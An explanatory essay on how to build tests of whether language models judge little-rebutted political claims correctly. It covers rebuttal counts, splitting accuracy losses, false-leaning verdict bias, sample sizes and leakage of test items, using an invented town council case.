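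Blocking known propaganda sites may not improve the verdicts much. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed, at 10 and 13 out of 34, though the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. The same claims may have been available on other sites. A blocklist also can't supply missing reporting, and it is unlikely to include a Facebook page about Tarnbridge.

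## How can a test separate ignorance from a failure to track truth?

A researcher has to know whether the Hale story is true before scoring a model's verdict on it. Researchers usually get their answers from fact-checks, but a claim that a fact-checker has rebutted is no longer a good test of how models handle unrebutted ones. This selection problem affects every archive study. Qazi and colleagues acknowledge that their collection may miss subtle misinformation that escaped formal scrutiny.

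Fact-checkers often produce the evidence as well as the verdict. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) give the example of a claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Before the fact-check, nobody had a reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks. The researchers studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false claims. The fact-checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases. In 49, they had to trace the claim to its source and show, for instance, that someone had misread a law or believed a satirical article.

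When a model has no way to trace the source of a claim of the second sort, abstaining is sensible. Test writers should therefore prefer claims that ordinary records contradict, as the two dates contradict the Hale story.

### Answers that don't come from fact-checks

Council minutes are the best source for a story like Hale's. They usually record who attended and what the council decided, and few websites copy them. That obscurity is also a drawback, because a model that has seen neither the minutes nor a news report can only abstain or guess. Interpreting the minutes also takes local knowledge, since a list of people "in attendance" may include officials who have no vote. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, argue that experts must help from the start, not just review the finished questions.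 They wrote their questions about American voting procedures with a political practitioner. For Tarnbridge, the expert might be a former council clerk.

Official election results cover thousands of small contests in a standard format, so a researcher can write true and false claims from them in bulk. Most of these claims test only whether a model remembers a name or a number. Voting guides such as the *Wahl-O-Mat* give party positions, which are easy to reverse into false claims. But the guides rarely cover town councils, and a model can often guess a position from the party's reputation.

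Another method is to take a true statement and change one detail. Nobody will have rebutted the new claim, but its wording may reveal that it is false. *FEVER*, a widely used set of claims based on Wikipedia, has this problem. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) points out that a reader can judge some of its claims without looking at any evidence.

Researchers can also use fact-checks published after a model's training cutoff. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 901 claims that fact-checkers examined between October and December 2025. Six models wrote a fact-check of each claim from memory, and the researchers compared its evidence with that in the professional article. Depending on the model, 17–29% of the claims passed all three similarity tests, which suggests that the model already had much of the evidence for those fact-checks.

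He and colleagues call these claims "contaminated" and remove them, because they want to test how well models find new evidence. For a test of truth-tracking, they are the most useful claims in the collection. One was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can work out that he would be ineligible from his birth in 2006 and the minimum age of 30, without having seen a rebuttal. (Strictly, an ineligible person could still announce a run.)

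The similarity tests are a rough guide to what a model knows. They flagged 23% of the claims for GPT-4o mini (cutoff October 2023) and 17% for GPT-5.2 (cutoff August 2025). The newer model probably knows at least as much about late 2025, so the tests may partly measure how closely a model's writing resembles a fact-check. Some new claims also revive old rumours, which may have older rebuttals.

### Estimating the number of rebuttals

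The researcher needs to estimate how many rebuttals a model might have seen. Fact-check databases are the easiest place to start. For *VeriTaS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) gathered about 398,000 records published between January 2016 and March 2026 from Google's fact-check search service and an archive called Data Commons. A researcher could search both for every test claim.

Finding no rebuttal in fact-check databases doesn't prove that none exists. The databases hold only formal fact-checks that publishers have tagged, and automatic matching can miss some of them. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) found that models match claims to existing fact-checks better in languages such as English, and that they favour some claims regardless of relevance. A Sinhala claim might therefore appear to have fewer rebuttals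 than it does. Someone who reads the language should check a sample by hand.

Searches of open training data can find informal rebuttals as well. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, developed a suitable method for medical text. To estimate how often an abbreviation appeared with its meaning, they counted the documents that contained both, had GPT-4o check up to 500 of them and scaled up the result. They also compared how often documents supported and refuted 12 disputed medical claims, such as a link between vaccines and autism. For political rebuttals, the estimate would be

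*R* = *N* × (*r* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of documents that mention the main names in the claim, *n* is the number sampled and *r* is the number in the sample that rebut the claim. Suppose 1,200 documents mention both a governor and a closed hospital, and 6 of 300 sampled documents rebut a rumour that connects them. The estimate is 24 rebuttals, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 52. That is precise enough to separate "dozens" from "none" or "thousands". For Hale, *N* might be 30, and the researcher could simply read them all.

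*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a free tool that counts exact phrases in 46 terabytes of text, including three web crawls from early 2025. Exact searches miss paraphrases and alternative spellings, so each name needs several queries.

Most commercial models have closed training data, so such counts are only a proxy. OLMo 2 is an open model, and *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches all of its training data, about 3.2 billion documents. A study could use exact counts for OLMo 2 and broad bands (such as none, one to ten, and more than a hundred) for other models. It should record the counts for each language instead of assuming that lower-resource languages contain few rebuttals. The link between repetition and recall holds across languages, according to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025).

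### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Even with good counts, a lower score on low-rebuttal claims could mean only that the model knows less about them. A short formula helps to separate the possibilities:

*A* = *kc* + (1 − *k*)*g*.

Here *A* is the model's overall accuracy, *k* is the share of claims whose supporting facts it knows, *c* is its accuracy on those claims and *g* is its accuracy on the rest. Suppose half the claims are true and the model must always give a verdict, guessing at random when it lacks the facts, so *g* = 0.5. The numbers in this example are invented.

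| Claims | *k* | *c* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well rebutted | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 90.5% |
| Low-rebuttal | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 × 0.70 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 59% |

Accuracy drops by 31.5 points, but how much of this we attribute to missing knowledge depends on whether we lower *k* or *c* first. If we lower *k* to 0.45 while leaving *c* at 0.95, accuracy falls by 20.25 points to 70.25%, and lowering *c* then reduces it by the other 11.25. If we lower *c* first, accuracy falls to 68%, and the missing knowledge represented by lowering *k* then accounts for only 9 points.

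Neither order is more correct, so a study should report both figures. They differ because the two problems overlap, since each missing fact lowers accuracy more in a model that would have used it well. If a developer wanted to improve on the 59%, teaching the model the missing facts would alone add 9 points. Getting it to use the facts it already has as well as it does for famous claims would alone add 11.25. The remaining 11.25 would come only from doing both. Averaging the two estimates for missing knowledge, which gives 14.6 points, would hide this overlap.

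*g* must also be measured, because a model may remember the verdict on a famous claim without knowing the facts behind it, which would push *g* above 0.5 for well-rebutted claims. If a model got 90% of verdicts right on claims whose supporting facts it didn't know, it would probably be recalling rebuttals.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that *g* can vary between models. They wrote multiple-choice questions about events after OLMo 2's release and removed any that at least one of three versions of the model answered correctly without seeing the options, even once in 11 attempts. On the remaining questions, the smallest version chose the right option about a third of the time and the largest about 44%. Random guessing would not produce that difference, so the larger model was probably using the plausibility of the options.

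Ye and colleagues warn that this filtering favours questions that models fail. A researcher could easily make the same mistake with local claims by keeping only the Tarnbridge claims that models got wrong, which would build the drop in accuracy into the test.

Their results also show why *k* has to be measured by questioning the model, not by searching its training data. For facts whose subjects appeared exactly once in that data, a probe separated right from wrong answers with a score of 84%, while the models answered only 54% of the questions correctly. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them is not a precise estimate of expression failure.

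Asking the model whether its own answer is right is no substitute either. The largest OLMo 2 model judged its answers correctly 80–84% of the time on material from its training data and 53–55% on newer material. The smallest model did better on newer material (61–66%) than on material from its training data (28–34%).

When a study allows a model to abstain, it should report abstentions separately for claims whose facts the model knows and claims whose facts it doesn't.

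### One vote, sixteen claims

A matched set of claims would supply the numbers for the formula. Suppose Tarnbridge's council has two parties, Civic and Union, and closing the library was unpopular. The researcher writes four claims in the form "[Name] was on the council when it voted to close the library in March 2024". Either party might print such a claim in a leaflet attacking the other.

| Councillor | Party | Time on the council | The claim is | Party it helps |
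|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale | Civic | Left November 2023 | False | Union |
| Moss | Union | Joined May 2024 | False | Civic |
| Dunn | Civic | 2019 to 2025 | True | Union |
| Price | Union | 2019 to 2025 | True | Civic |

To judge either claim, a model needs to know when the councillor served and when the council voted. If it knows these dates for both Hale and Moss but rejects only the claim about Hale, it may be treating the parties differently. One such case could be chance, but a consistent pattern over many votes would not be.

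Writing all four claims in a second language, such as Polish, makes eight. The other eight come from a similar vote in another town, where fact-checkers have rebutted the equivalent rumours. The towns should match in size, year of the vote and amount of ordinary news coverage. Perfect matches are unlikely, because fact-checkers choose claims that are already getting attention, but the supporting questions will show how much more information the model has about the second town. True claims have no rebuttals, so each is paired with a true claim from the second town that a fact-checker has published as correct.

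The researcher then asks, in separate conversations, when each councillor served and when the council voted. Open questions are better than yes-or-no questions, which a model can answer correctly by guessing. The model might count as knowing the facts if it gets the necessary dates right in at least four of five attempts. Finally, the researcher puts the dates in the prompt and asks about the claim again.

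| Knows the dates | Verdict from memory | Verdict with dates supplied | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Wrong, or abstains | Right | Missing knowledge, or a failure to retrieve it |
| Yes | Wrong | Right | Failure to combine remembered facts, or to express the conclusion |
| Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Failure to reason from the dates, or bias about the party |
| No | Right | Right | A recalled verdict, or a lucky guess |

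For the failures in the second row, letting the model reason in writing may show whether it reached the right conclusion before giving the wrong answer. With an open model, the researcher could also use a probe to check this. The researcher could also add a loaded question, such as why Hale had not stopped the closure while on the council.

### The "always false" shortcut

In a test made up only of false rumours, a model that calls everything false gets a perfect score. It is easy to build such a test by accident from fact-check archives, because they contain few true claims. Rothermel and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of fact-check records yielded a fully accurate claim. The 2024 part of the sample in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) had 470 false claims and 30 true ones.

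Some recent models lean towards "false". Rothermel and colleagues had several models rate 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, half of them accurate, on a scale from −1 (false or misleading) to 1 (accurate). They scored each model by its average squared error, so a model that always answered 0, for "not enough information", would score about 1.

| Model | Accurate claims, no search | False or misleading claims, no search | Accurate claims, search | False or misleading claims, search |
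|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.210 | 0.049 | 0.643 | 0.132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.179 | 0.240 | 0.544 | 0.166 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.572 | 0.337 | 0.161 | 0.202 |

Gemini looks almost perfect if it is tested only on false claims, but without search it did worse on accurate claims than if it had always said it lacked information. These claims were newer than the models' training data and many involved images or videos, so the lean toward judging claims false may be weaker on older, text-only claims. But it also appears in a test of climate claims in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), where Llama 3.1 70B answered "refutes" for over 85% of the claims, though that was correct for fewer than 20%. Models can also lean toward judging claims true. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GLM-4 did better on true claims than on false ones.

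Balanced sets help, and so does a score that gives no credit for leaning either way:

*D* = (share of true claims called true) − (share of false claims called true).

A model that calls 90% of claims false, regardless of their content, scores 90% on a test containing only false rumours and 50% on one with equal numbers of true and false claims. Its *D* is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0, because it accepts 10% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. A perfect model has a *D* of 1.

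The true claims also have to read like the false ones. Rothermel and colleagues made most of their true claims by having models correct false ones, then threw out 23% of the corrections for reasons such as being too specific or not worth sharing. GPT-5.2 still did somewhat better on the corrected claims (error of 0.460) than on claims that had been true from the start (0.577), while Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both.

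Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) had a similar problem in *M4FC*, where the generated true claims were longer than the real false ones. They also note that many fact-checkers working in languages other than English never publish on true claims, so in an unbalanced set the language alone can help predict the verdict. A simple check is to replace every name, place and date with a blank and train a classifier on what remains. If it does much better than 50% on new claims, the wording reveals which claims are true.

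### How many claims are enough?

The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that if a difference of a given size is real, the test will detect it four times out of five. At the 5% significance level, the number of claims needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

To tell 90% accuracy from 80%, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 claims per group.

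That figure assumes independent claims, but a model that knows the date of a vote has an advantage on all four claims about it. If the results for claims about the same vote have a correlation of 0.3, the number of claims needed rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. Each group then needs about 380 claims, from 95 votes.

Estimating *c* takes even more claims, because only those whose facts the model has learned count towards it. With *k* at 0.45, a researcher would need about 444 independent low-rebuttal claims to get 200 usable ones. Large differences take far fewer claims to detect. Distinguishing the 95% from the 70% in the invented example would take only about 35 usable claims per group.

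It is harder to test whether the gap between well-rebutted and low-rebuttal claims is wider in Polish than in English, because detecting a 10-point difference between two gaps takes roughly four times as many claims as detecting a single 10-point gap. Using the same claims in both languages reduces the number. Small subgroups are a common weakness in existing work. After He and colleagues removed every claim that any of their six models might have known about, 154 were left, and only 19 of those were true.

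### Translation, ageing and leaks

If all the claims are first written in English, the Polish versions may sound translated, and the test will also measure the effect of that. It is better to write half the claims first in English and half first in Polish, name the town and country in each one, and have native speakers check the grammar and the spelling of names.

A claim's truth can also change over time. "Hale is on the council" was true in October 2023 and false by that December, so every claim needs a date. Newer models may also have learned rebuttals that did not exist when the researcher wrote the test, so an old test can make a new model look more truthful than it is. Rothermel and colleagues found that average error rose from about 0.6 on claims from before a model's cutoff to above 0.8 on later ones.

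Two projects deal with this by adding or regenerating claims automatically. *VeriTaS* adds 1,000 claims each quarter for about $660. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) contains 9,970 true and 6,022 false claims in five languages, built from Community Notes, the corrections that X users write for misleading posts. Its team can rebuild the set whenever X releases new notes. They test on the most recent claims and keep all claims from one post together, so that a model isn't trained on one and tested on another. The automatic labels may contain errors, though. When the team judged a sample independently, they agreed with 90.3% of the labels, so even a perfect model might score only about 90%. Both projects also depend on published corrections, so neither can supply a claim like the Hale story.

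Publishing a test of low-rebuttal claims can also spoil it. A public file that lists the Hale story as false is itself a rebuttal, and the next generation of models may train on it. Xu and colleagues found that up to 40% of the entries in one well-known reading test had leaked into web crawls. They cut each entry into overlapping 50-character strings and class it as "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appear in the crawl. A one-sentence claim yields only a handful of such strings, so a researcher should also search for the councillor's name together with the verdict.

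Keeping the whole test secret would help stop models from learning the answers, but then nobody else could check those answers or repeat the work. Norman and colleagues want benchmark questions, code and scores to be public for this reason. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and the claims for half of the towns and hold back the other half until a newer set can replace them. If later models improved much more on the published towns than on the hidden ones, they would probably have learned the published answers.
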